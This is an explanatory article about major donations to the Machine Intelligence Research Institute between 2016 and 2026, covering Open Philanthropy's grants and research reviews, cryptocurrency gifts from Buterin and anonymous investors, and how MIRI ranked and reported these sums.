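# Major donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as reported on its blog

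## MIRI, its donors and the announcements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It does research and public outreach to keep artificial superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) from causing human extinction. MIRI depends on donations, and between September 2016 and June 2026 it announced several large ones on its blog, ranging from $500,000 to more than $15 million. Most of that money came from a few donors: the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and its main funder Dustin Moskovitz, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and some cryptocurrency investors whom MIRI did not name.

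Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, the original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had come to see that getting such an AI to share human values was a problem, and most of the research turned to this problem, now called alignment. The organisation took its present name in 2013. For the next few years its researchers worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, and in 2017 they added a line of research that involved more engineering. By 2020 the leadership had grown pessimistic about both. Since 2023 MIRI has put much of its effort into warning the public and governments, and it now argues that the only reasonable response is to stop AI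 development until someone solves alignment. Between 2016 and 2026, the organisation that donors were funding changed from something like a small mathematics institute to a group known mostly for public argument and policy work.

MIRI reports its activities on its blog, now headed *MIRI Updates*. In 2026 it used the blog for policy memos, a book giveaway and the launch of a news channel about AI. In earlier years it also published monthly newsletters there, and it often announced a big gift in a post and again in the next newsletter.

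Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says that for most of its history it worked primarily as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures. MIRI's early posts call it the Open Philanthropy Project. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name again, to Coefficient Giving, because it had begun to work with many other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). MIRI credited the $10 million gift of 2026 to Moskovitz by name and did not mention Coefficient Giving.

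Buterin invented the Ethereum network and tends to donate in its currency, Ether (ETH). In April 2022 he sent 1,500 Ether, about $5 million, to relief efforts for Ukraine. Fortune (2022) noted that the recipients announced those gifts and Buterin did not. MIRI likewise announced his gifts to it.

### The financial terms

An organisation's reserves are the money it holds on a given date. Reserves divided by planned yearly spending give the runway, which is how long it could keep operating if no more money came in. A hypothetical charity with $3 million in reserves and a budget of $2 million a year has a runway of 1.5 years. If it hires until the budget reaches $3 million, the same reserves last only one year. A growing organisation can therefore receive record gifts and still need to raise money.

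A recipient can spend a general support grant on any of its work, but a grant for several years usually arrives in parts, called disbursements. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI was $3.75 million, at $1.25 million a year.

The recipient of a time-restricted gift may hold all the money from the start but can spend only a set amount each year, which makes the simple runway calculation misleading. Suppose the invented charity, still on its $2 million budget, receives $6 million, of which it may spend $1 million a year. Its reserves are now $9 million, and 9 ÷ 2 gives a runway of 4.5 years. But it spends $1 million a year from the gift and $1 million from its unrestricted money, which runs out after three years. In the fourth year it has only $1 million available for a $2 million budget, and another $2 million in the bank that it cannot spend yet. MIRI's largest gift, in 2021,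 had a limit of this kind.

A donor who offers a matching gift promises money on condition that others give, usually dollar for dollar up to a cap. The *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) reports that the professional poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley ran a matching challenge for ten organisations in December 2017, with a cap of $300,000 for MIRI. Donors reached the cap within two weeks.

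MIRI also described several of its gifts as surprises. A large gift that the recipient neither expected nor budgeted for is a windfall.

### The eight announcements

MIRI announced these gifts in eight posts:

| Date of post | Donor | Sum | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | One-year grant |
| July 2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | $1.01 million | Ether |
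| November 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million | Three-year general support grant |
| January 2018 | Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | Ether |
| September 2018 | "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2" | $1.02 million | Donation through a tax-advantaged Canadian fund |
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 | Two-year general support grant |
| May 2021 | The anonymous investor of July 2017 | $15,592,829 | MKR tokens, time-restricted |
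| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4,378,159 | Ether |
| June 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | Donation |
| June 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | Donation |
| June 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | Matching gift |

MKR is a token that gives its holders votes in MakerDAO, a lending and stablecoin project on Ethereum. The May 2021 sum is what MIRI received from selling the tokens.

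Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote the September 2016 post. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, wrote both 2018 posts. Rob Bensinger wrote the April 2020 post, and Colm Ó Riain, whose job included donor relationships, wrote the May 2021 post.

Some of the posts also reported smaller grants. In September 2018, for example, MIRI listed $489,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaking fund in the effective altruism movement. The eight posts do not include a large two-year grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2019. MIRI announced it as $2,112,500, but Open Philanthropy's page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), gives $2,652,500 after an addition later that year. The grant was not a record, but it counts towards Open Philanthropy's total.

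### What "largest" meant

In seven of the eight posts, MIRI called something its largest yet. Growth explains part of this. The record for a single gift rose from roughly $500,000 to $15.6 million in under five years, so no record stood for long. The $1.01 million donation announced in *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) arrived on 30 May 2017, and Open Philanthropy's next award exceeded it that October.

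The rest of the explanation is that MIRI kept changing what it ranked. In September 2016 MIRI (2016) called Open Philanthropy's $500,000 its largest grant but its second-largest single contribution. Here a grant is an award from a grantmaking institution, while a contribution is any gift. The largest contribution probably came from Jed McCaleb, who created the payment network Ripple and gave MIRI about $500,000 in Ripple's currency, XRP. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* reported it as the largest single contribution MIRI had received, at the exchange rate of the day. McCaleb's gift made up a third of MIRI's contributions in 2013, according to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018). MIRI did not always keep the two labels apart. Bourgon's post of September 2018 calls the second Ethereum investor's $1.02 million a "donation", while MIRI's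 *September 2018 Newsletter* (2018) calls it a "grant".

MIRI also changed how it counted multi-year awards when ranking contributions. *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, posted in November 2017, described the $3.75 million award as "by far" the largest contribution to date. Two months later, MIRI ranked Buterin's Ether third among single contributions, behind the anonymous investor's $1.01 million and the first payment of the Open Philanthropy award, $1.25 million. The order is the same whether the full award or the first payment is counted, but the full award was 3.7 times the investor's gift, while the first payment was only about a quarter larger than it. Ranking by the payment is defensible, since MIRI had received only that much. In May 2021, however, MIRI ranked Buterin's new gift third again and counted the whole of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of 2020.

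By then the choice of unit could turn the order round:

| Measure, as of May 2021 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gift or award | Anonymous investor, $15.6M | Open Philanthropy, $7.7M | Buterin, $4.4M |
| Amount available for one year | Buterin, $4.4M | Open Philanthropy, $3.9M | Anonymous investor, $2.5M |
| All gifts and awards from the donor so far | Anonymous investor, $16.6M | Open Philanthropy, $14.8M | Buterin, over $5.3M |

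The middle row assumes that Open Philanthropy paid its 2020 grant in two equal halves, which puts Buterin's gift first. In April 2020 MIRI wrote that the grant, together with the roughly $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 award, amounted to $4.38 million a year for two years. If Open Philanthropy instead sized its payments to reach that figure in each year, the second payment would have been $4,380,000, and Buterin's gift would be second by less than $2,000. The anonymous investor is last in that row under either assumption, because MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the MKR gift in 2021.

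The bottom row is relevant to a different claim. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* says the anonymous gift is its largest donation and also makes the investor who gave it its "largest all-time supporter". The totals across years support the second statement. The investor's two gifts add up to $16.6 million. Open Philanthropy's general grants of 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, plus $150,000 in 2018 for a programme to retrain people for alignment work, add up to just under $14.8 million. That agrees with the figure of "over $14.7 million" by July 2022 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

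Whether the investor still holds that title depends on who counts as one donor. Moskovitz's $10 million alone is well short of $16.6 million, but most of Open Philanthropy's money also came from him and Tuna. If its grants are counted as theirs, except for the $1.46 million of the 2020 grant that came from other funders, the couple has given roughly $23 million, including the 2026 gift. MIRI did not attempt this ranking in 2026.

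MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes the December 2025 drive as the organisation's largest fundraiser ever, at $3.4 million against $2.5 million for December 2017. Both totals include matching gifts, which came to $1.6 million in 2025 and about $300,000 in 2017. MIRI was entitled to count the matches, but other donors gave more in 2017, about $2.2 million compared with $1.8 million in 2025.

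### Reading the posts with some care

MIRI wrote these posts to thank donors, and often to ask for more. In 2016 Soares told readers that MIRI's growth plans assumed continued support from others, and that a fundraiser would open later that month. In the November 2017 post, MIRI promised to announce fundraising goals on 1 December. In September 2018 Bourgon pointed supporters outside the United States to a page on tax-advantaged giving. An organisation seeking donations has an obvious reason to lead with the biggest number and choose the unit that makes the news sound best. Soares still reported, in the post announcing the first grant, that outside reviews of MIRI's papers were "generally negative".

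The dollar figures are reliable to about one per cent, which is good enough for every ranking above except the near-tie between Buterin and Open Philanthropy. Bourgon warned in the review of 2017 that its amounts might differ slightly from the audited statements, and some also differ from MIRI's other posts. The poker players' match is $300,000 in the January 2018 post and $295,899 in the review. Buterin's 2017 gift is $763,970 in that post and $764,970 in the review, and the difference of exactly $1,000 looks more like a typing error than a new valuation of the Ether. The number of donors to the 2017 fundraiser varies more, with 358 in the January 2018 post and 341 in MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018). The 2026 post gives the total for MIRI's 2025 fundraiser as both $3,402,437 and $3,409,437, and only the first equals donations plus match.

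## Open Philanthropy's grants and its doubts about MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI rose from $500,000 a year in 2016 to about $4.4 million in 2020. Its stated opinion of MIRI's research improved much less. It had "strong reservations" in 2016 and was still sceptical on balance in 2017. In 2019 and 2020 it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before. The grants grew mainly because from 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to pay for about half of MIRI's budget, which kept growing.

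### The review of 2016

When Open Philanthropy considered its first grant, MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and held about $2.5 million in reserves. MIRI worked outside academia, often on questions that belonged to no academic subfield. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that few people clearly had the right background to evaluate the research, so it asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and recruited people to read them.

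All five came from agent foundations. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory handles this badly. For example, it gives the statement that some very distant digit of π is a 7 a probability of 1 or 0, because the statement is either true or false, but 1/10 is a reasonable estimate for someone who can't compute the digit.

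The other paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about self-reference. A program might be designed to install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a sufficiently rich logical system cannot prove its own consistency, which seems to prevent the program from proving the safety of a successor that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a partial workaround in existing proof-checking software.

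Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each paper. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous, wrote outside reviews. The fifth result, logical induction, had no paper yet, and MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda as a whole.

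The readers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy said its advisers saw the total output as what one might expect from an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

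The individual reviews varied more than this summary suggests. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper called it an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project straight away. One adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected real AI systems to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems.

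The paper "Inductive Coherence" fared worse. It describes an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements settle on consistent values if it runs long enough. An outside reviewer objected that the algorithm is extraordinarily slow, and that anyone who stops it early can't be sure its current estimate is close to the final one. One of the advisers had an objection that a faster algorithm would not answer. The adviser argued that a system can be perfectly safe despite missing some pattern if it knows how uncertain it is, but that one satisfying the paper's criterion may still be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time.

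### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against it because of the review, but thought one could argue for any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 as the sum that would best signal its attitude, and compared that amount to what it expected to give stronger academic groups in the field.

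Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money partly because it doubted its own verdict on the research. Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. If he was right, the research could be very valuable, and few other funders were likely to pay for it. MIRI had also just started a second research agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning. Open Philanthropy had barely examined this agenda and thought it might like it better.

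Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give an AI the right values since at least 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and it had inspired or assisted other researchers whose work Open Philanthropy valued. MIRI's staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy felt that this alone deserved some payment. But it also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

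Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance that it would renew the grant after one year and planned a deeper reassessment after two. To renew after two years, it would probably want a clearer case that agent foundations was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) explains that the grant partly made up for a weak fundraiser that autumn.

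### MIRI's reply and logical induction

Nate Soares accepted much of the criticism. In the post announcing the grant, he called the reviewers' points generally reasonable, meaning that he either agreed with them or thought they would take a longer conversation to settle. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) went through the reviews one by one. When a reviewer found gaps in a proof in the paper "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. He also agreed that neither this paper nor "Inductive Coherence" was very compelling by itself.

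He defended the papers by arguing that they belonged together. "Inductive Coherence" shows how to respect logical relations between statements, so that if two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows which is false. "Asymptotic Convergence" shows how to learn from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π, one is as confident that some later digit is a 5 as that it is a 3. The simple methods for doing these two things turned out to conflict. Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI developed logical induction from the attempt to reconcile them. It is a single method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements that does both.

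If Soares was right, the outside reviewers had judged two intermediate steps without seeing the result they led to. This happened partly because MIRI had asked for confidentiality and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, to learn whether an additional hire would be productive. Soares had also counted the two papers as one result in his list of five. The reviewers never received another item on that list, a paper on a problem in game theory, although he put its chance of a good outside review at over 40%, higher than for any paper they did read.

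### The 2017 grant and the one-half rule

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in October 2017, sooner than planned and at two and a half times the previous yearly rate. It gave two main reasons on the new grant's page. First, a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field had reviewed logical induction very positively. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's work. Second, it had since made several more grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI looked less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over others.

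After the review, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which can be enough for a funder willing to support projects that will probably fail.

Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on MIRI's budget. It usually preferred not to supply more than half of an organisation's funding, because a charity that depends on one funder may collapse if that funder leaves. Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs Later (2016 Update)* (2016), published when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy, also raises the concern that if it routinely filled every funding gap it found, other donors would have an incentive to avoid the causes it supported and leave it to fund them.

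MIRI gave Open Philanthropy a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend in 2018–2020. Half of this was $1.25 million a year, which implies an estimate of $2.5 million a year. MIRI reported that the increase depended on its ability to raise the other half elsewhere. The arrangement resembled a matching gift, except that the yearly sum was fixed in advance. The condition was not very demanding, since MIRI had taken in $1.6 million in 2015, before its first Open Philanthropy grant. Open Philanthropy was open to paying more if MIRI found good uses for a larger budget and other donors kept providing their half.

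### Grants by committee

MIRI (2019) announced a grant from Open Philanthropy of $2,112,500 over two years, in addition to the 2017 grant, which had $1.25 million still to be paid. A new committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers had set the amount.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes how this worked. Members read material from several organisations and met to discuss them. Each member then proposed how to divide a set budget among the organisations, with the option to save some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. It chose averaging over a majority vote or consensus to leave room for individual judgement. If two members of a five-person committee would give an organisation $5 million and the other three would give nothing, averaging yields $2 million, while a majority vote yields nothing. An organisation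 like MIRI, with a few strong supporters and many doubters, could do well under this system, though Open Philanthropy did not publish the individual votes on MIRI.

Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because it found it hard to decide how much to give its larger grantees in effective altruism, and did not think it understood them well enough to provide the oversight it wanted. It also said that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations had been deeper than they were. This caution was relevant to anyone who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did. Open Philanthropy published a long account of the evidence for and against its $500,000 grant in 2016. For its $7.7 million grant in 2020, it wrote two short paragraphs, referring readers to its earlier write-ups for the pros and cons and to the committee for the amount.

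In November 2019, Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to its 2019 award to MIRI, which was originally $2,112,500. MIRI wrote in April 2020 that "the second half" of the grant, about $1.06 million, was still to come. It meant half of the original award, since half of the enlarged award would have been $1,326,250. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy had already paid out the $540,000 in 2019.

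### The 2020 grant and Ben Delo

The 2020 grant of $7,703,750 and the $1,056,250 left from the 2019 award add up to $8,760,000, or $4.38 million a year for two years. MIRI put this at roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, so Open Philanthropy appears to have exceeded the limit of one half. The percentage implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, nearly three times the conservative estimate of 2017.

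The announcement offers a possible explanation. MIRI credited $1.46 million of the grant to a new partnership between Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. The rest, about $6.24 million, came from Open Philanthropy's main funders. Separating the two sources gives this:

| Source | Two years | Per year | Share of a $7.3M budget |
|---|---|---|---|
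| Main funders, 2020 grant | $6,243,750 | $3.12M | 43% |
| Main funders, rest of 2019 grant | $1,056,250 | $0.53M | 7% |
| Main funders together | $7,300,000 | $3.65M | 50% |
| Credited to Delo | $1,460,000 | $0.73M | 10% |
| Total | $8,760,000 | $4.38M | 60% |

The main funders' part comes to exactly $7.3 million, which is half of the two-year budget if MIRI's 60% is accurate. Open Philanthropy seems to have kept its main funders' part within its limit and counted Delo as a separate donor. Neither organisation gave this as the reason, and MIRI's percentage was only approximate, but such round figures are unlikely to be a coincidence. The limit was a preference that Open Philanthropy "typically" followed but had never promised to observe.

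MIRI never received Delo's money. It later added to its post that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership, that the size of the grant was unaffected and that other funders had provided the money. MIRI gave no reason for the decision, but Open Philanthropy explained in an update to its own announcement of the partnership that it had withdrawn following legal charges against Delo. On 1 October 2020, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York had announced an indictment of Delo and three colleagues, alleging that they had wilfully failed to set up an adequate anti-money-laundering programme at BitMEX.

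The "other funders" in MIRI's update were Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy wrote that they ultimately provided all the money for the affected grants and that it had never received anything from Delo. Good Ventures' own listing, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*, still gives the lower figure of $6,243,750, so the couple may have paid the remainder some other way, or nobody updated the entry. Including Delo's intended share raises their total support for MIRI from about $23 million to about $24.8 million, counting Moskovitz's 2026 gift. It also means they paid for about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget, despite the preference for half.

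The 2020 grant covered two years, and Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022, handing its role to two grantmaking teams. Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2020 already account for the total of just over $14.7 million that the EA Forum lists as of July 2022, so it made no other large grant before then. The committee and the grant ended at about the same time, but that doesn't show that the two were connected or that Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about the research.

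### Where the two sides disagreed

Soares and the advisers both expected that, by default, the people who built the first smarter-than-human AI would lack a principled understanding of how it reasoned. Soares guessed that they disagreed about how hard it would be to align such a system without that understanding. He thought it would be very hard, and he was more optimistic than the advisers that basic research could change what kind of powerful AI came first. Anyone who holds both of his views has good reason to study idealised reasoning years before it has any application. That reason is much weaker for someone who thinks that AI will come out of deep learning whatever MIRI does, and that researchers can make it safe by working on it directly.

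The advisers' view of what kind of AI would come first has held up better, since deep learning produced today's leading systems. By 2020, MIRI's own leadership had also grown pessimistic about its research. But Soares could still have been right about how hard alignment is without a theory of reasoning, even if the programme he backed was too slow or had little chance of changing how other people built AI.

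The other dispute was about whether outsiders could judge the work. Soares had predicted most of the lukewarm reception before the reviews came in. For "Inductive Coherence" he gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would answer "meh", with 20% each for good and bad. His prediction about the proofs was less accurate, since he had written that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. MIRI argued more broadly that readers without time for a long exchange would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their indifference is weak evidence against the research. But the same argument would apply equally well to bad research. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw no compelling alternative to its existing methods.

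MIRI's claim bears on the favourable review of 2017. If strong researchers seldom like this kind of work even when it is good, and almost never when it is bad, then a favourable review from one of them deserves more weight. How much more depends on how many Open Philanthropy approached, because a funder who asks enough experts will eventually find one who is enthusiastic. The page for the 2017 grant doesn't give the number. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

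## Gifts from Vitalik Buterin and other cryptocurrency holders

The gifts from cryptocurrency holders that MIRI itemised between 2013 and 2021 add up to about $24 million, $20 million of which MIRI announced in a single post in May 2021. Open Philanthropy had given just under $14.8 million by 2021. The cryptocurrency holders explained their gifts much less than Open Philanthropy did.

### Jed McCaleb's XRP

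The first large gift of this kind was Jed McCaleb's donation of XRP, Ripple's currency. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, told CoinDesk that he had decided in late 2013 that MIRI should accept XRP as well as bitcoin, and had asked McCaleb for advice. McCaleb answered that he had already been thinking of donating.

MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) valued the XRP at $525,000, using the market price at the time of the gift. That was a third of the year's donations and more than twice the next largest gift, $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. One XRP was worth about two cents, so MIRI had something like 25 million of them. Muehlhauser said MIRI was converting some into dollars and bitcoin, selling some to supporters and keeping "a significant chunk" as an investment.

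The price of XRP rose sharply soon after the gift. By 27 March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for roughly $227,000. At the average price of those sales, the whole holding would have sold for about $908,000, or 1.7 times the original valuation. Muehlhauser wrote only that MIRI might well end up with $525,000 or more. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list last updated in April 2026, credits McCaleb with $773,137, but this includes any later gifts, so it doesn't show how much MIRI finally received for the XRP.

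### The boom of 2017 and the following year

In May 2017, an anonymous investor gave MIRI Ether worth $1.01 million. In its July newsletter, MIRI (2017) called this its largest donation to date. The investor probably lived outside the United States, since MIRI later said the gift was the main reason the share of its support from abroad had doubled to 42%.

MIRI received more cryptocurrency during its December fundraiser. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin, the poker players made their matching gift in bitcoin, and Buterin gave Ether worth $763,970 at the very end. By MIRI's count, cryptocurrency made up 66% of the $2.5 million it raised that month.

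MIRI said that cryptocurrency made up about 42% of its $5,849,500 in contributions for the year, and that the remaining $3.4 million or so was still 1.5 times what it had raised in 2016. The 42% is probably a little low. MIRI's four largest cryptocurrency gifts alone total $2.44 million, or 41.7% of contributions, which leaves $3.41 million. MIRI therefore seems to have counted only those four and left out smaller ones, such as $59,251 from Marius van Voorden. If the 66% for December is right, cryptocurrency brought in about $1.65 million that month and, with the gift in May, $2.66 million over the year. That is 45% of the total, and the remaining $3.2 million is 1.4 times the 2016 figure.

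Most of the growth in MIRI's fundraising outside cryptocurrency came from Open Philanthropy, which paid MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $1.25 million in 2017. Excluding both sources, MIRI raised about 10–20% more in 2017 than in 2016.

In 2018, "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who was based in Canada, gave $1.02 million through a fund that the charity Rethink Charity Forward had set up for MIRI's Canadian supporters. The investor or the fund probably sold any Ether before the money reached MIRI, because Civic Intelligence, a website with data from nonprofits' tax returns, lists only $208,943 of non-cash gifts to MIRI for 2018, all in securities.

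Cryptocurrency prices had fallen a long way by the end of that year, and holders supplied only about 6% of the $951,817 reported in MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*. More than half of that share came from an experiment in which the company WeTrust tested a matching formula that Buterin had devised with Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig. In the basic version of the formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a hundred donations of $1 would produce $10,000, while a single donation of $100 would produce only $100. MIRI received 64 qualifying donations, compared with 22 for the runner-up, and won over 91% of the matching money, but the campaign brought in only a little more than $31,000.

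### The two gifts of May 2021

The largest gift in MIRI's history was 3,001 MKR tokens, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The day before the announcement, Buterin had unexpectedly donated 1,050 Ether, which MIRI valued at $4,378,159. According to Intellispect, another website that republishes tax data, MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, so the two gifts made up more than three quarters of that total.

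MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the MKR money in each year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI mentioned no such condition on Buterin's gift.

The restriction makes a large difference to how the gift looks. With a budget of $7 million a year, which is close to the $6.8 million that MIRI spent in 2021, $15.6 million is enough for more than two years. But the $2.5 million limit covers only about 36% of the budget in each of the first four years. The table compares the two cases, in millions of dollars, and assumes that MIRI would have spent an unrestricted gift as fast as its budget allowed:

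| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by the gift, no restriction | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 15.6 |
| Still to raise, no restriction | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 19.4 |
| Paid by the gift, with restriction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| Still to raise, with restriction | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 19.4 |

MIRI has to raise $19.4 million from other sources over five years, with or without the restriction. Without it, MIRI could skip fundraising for two years but would then have to replace nearly all its income. Under the restriction, it instead needs $4.5 million from elsewhere in each of the first four years and $1.4 million in the fifth. Buterin's gift would have covered almost all of the gap in one of the first four years.

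MIRI seems to have used its allowance in the first year. Spending the full $2.5 million would have left about $13.1 million of the MKR money restricted at the end of 2021. Intellispect lists MIRI's total net assets with donor restrictions at that date as $14.0 million, so the other $0.9 million or so may have come from smaller restricted gifts.

MIRI has contradicted itself about who gave the MKR. The announcement credits the investor who had donated $1.01 million in Ether in 2017. *Transparency and Financials*, a standing page on MIRI's website, lists one anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021, and "a different" one who gave in 2017. Both versions are too specific to look like careless errors. The contradiction hardly affects the ranking of donors, because the two investors' earlier gifts were almost the same size.

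### What the donors said about their reasons

Buterin is the only one of the large cryptocurrency donors from 2017 onwards whose thinking about MIRI is on record. *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is a podcast interview with him, published about 20 months before his larger gift. In it, he named MIRI as one of the "big four" recipients of his donations. The others were the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and the SENS Research Foundation, which works on life extension.

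His reasons for caring about AI were fairly standard for a supporter of effective altruism. He thought a nuclear war might kill a billion people but humanity could recover within a couple of decades. He saw risks that could kill everyone as much worse, because extinction would end any chance of "humanity reaching the stars". He described AI risk as very scary and said that the benefits of blockchains wouldn't matter if an AI destroyed the world.

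He was much less sure about how to choose a charity. As an outsider, he found it hard to tell serious projects from "overexcited idealists", and he said that "even MIRI has its fair share of critics". He saw poverty reduction as safer, but with a lower return. When the interview touched on functional decision theory, an account of rational choice that MIRI researchers had introduced, Buterin said he found such ideas philosophically interesting but thought that some people attached "magical properties" to them. For example, he rejected the idea that people would stop free-riding on public goods if they adopted the right way of thinking.

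This suggests that he gave to MIRI as one bet among several, without judging its research in detail. His gifts in 2021 fit this. In the same week that he gave to MIRI, he gave GiveWell 13,292 Ether, more than twelve times as much, and sent tokens nominally worth about $1 billion to a Covid relief fund in India. He later told 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice nonprofit behind both interviews, that he had spread his donations from that time broadly, with the largest share going to global public health. He called this a habit of trying to "half-ass" every charity philosophy at once.

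In that second interview, from 2024, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%, down from about 10% a year earlier. He wanted to speed up defensive technologies, for instance in cybersecurity, and accepted that some sectors might also have to slow down. MIRI's demand to stop AI development goes much further, which may be one reason Buterin has given it almost nothing since 2021. His total on MIRI's donor list was $5,411,216 as of April 2026. He had given over $1 million before the $4.4 million gift, so any later donations come to about $33,000 at most. But he had never given on a regular schedule, so a gap of several years is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

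The anonymous investors published no reasons for their gifts, and MIRI gave none beyond calling the donor of the MKR a long-time supporter. The limit on yearly spending suggests that this donor wanted to support MIRI for several years rather than pay for a sudden expansion, but the announcement doesn't explain the limit. The timing makes the lack of explanation more frustrating, because MIRI described itself in its tax return for 2021 as "winding down" the research directions it had started in 2017. The donor may have wanted to back whatever MIRI's staff decided to do next, or may have cared mostly about the older mathematical work, which continued.

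Open Philanthropy had published its reviewers' objections and its own doubts, so anyone who disagreed could check the argument. The anonymous investors gave about $17.6 million in total, but an outsider can learn very little from their donations about whether MIRI's work was good. The investors may have studied the research closely, or just made a lot of money and trusted the people at MIRI.

### Selling at once or holding

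MIRI reported clearly on the sale of only one of the large gifts that it received as cryptocurrency:

| Gift | Value stated by MIRI | What MIRI reported about a sale |
|---|---|---|
| McCaleb, XRP | $525,000 | About a quarter of its XRP sold by March 2014 |
| Anonymous investor, Ether, 2017 | $1.01 million | Nothing |
| Calderon, bitcoin, 2017 | $367,575 | Nothing |
| Poker players, bitcoin, 2017 | $295,899 | Nothing |
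| Buterin, Ether, 2017 | $763,970 | Nothing |
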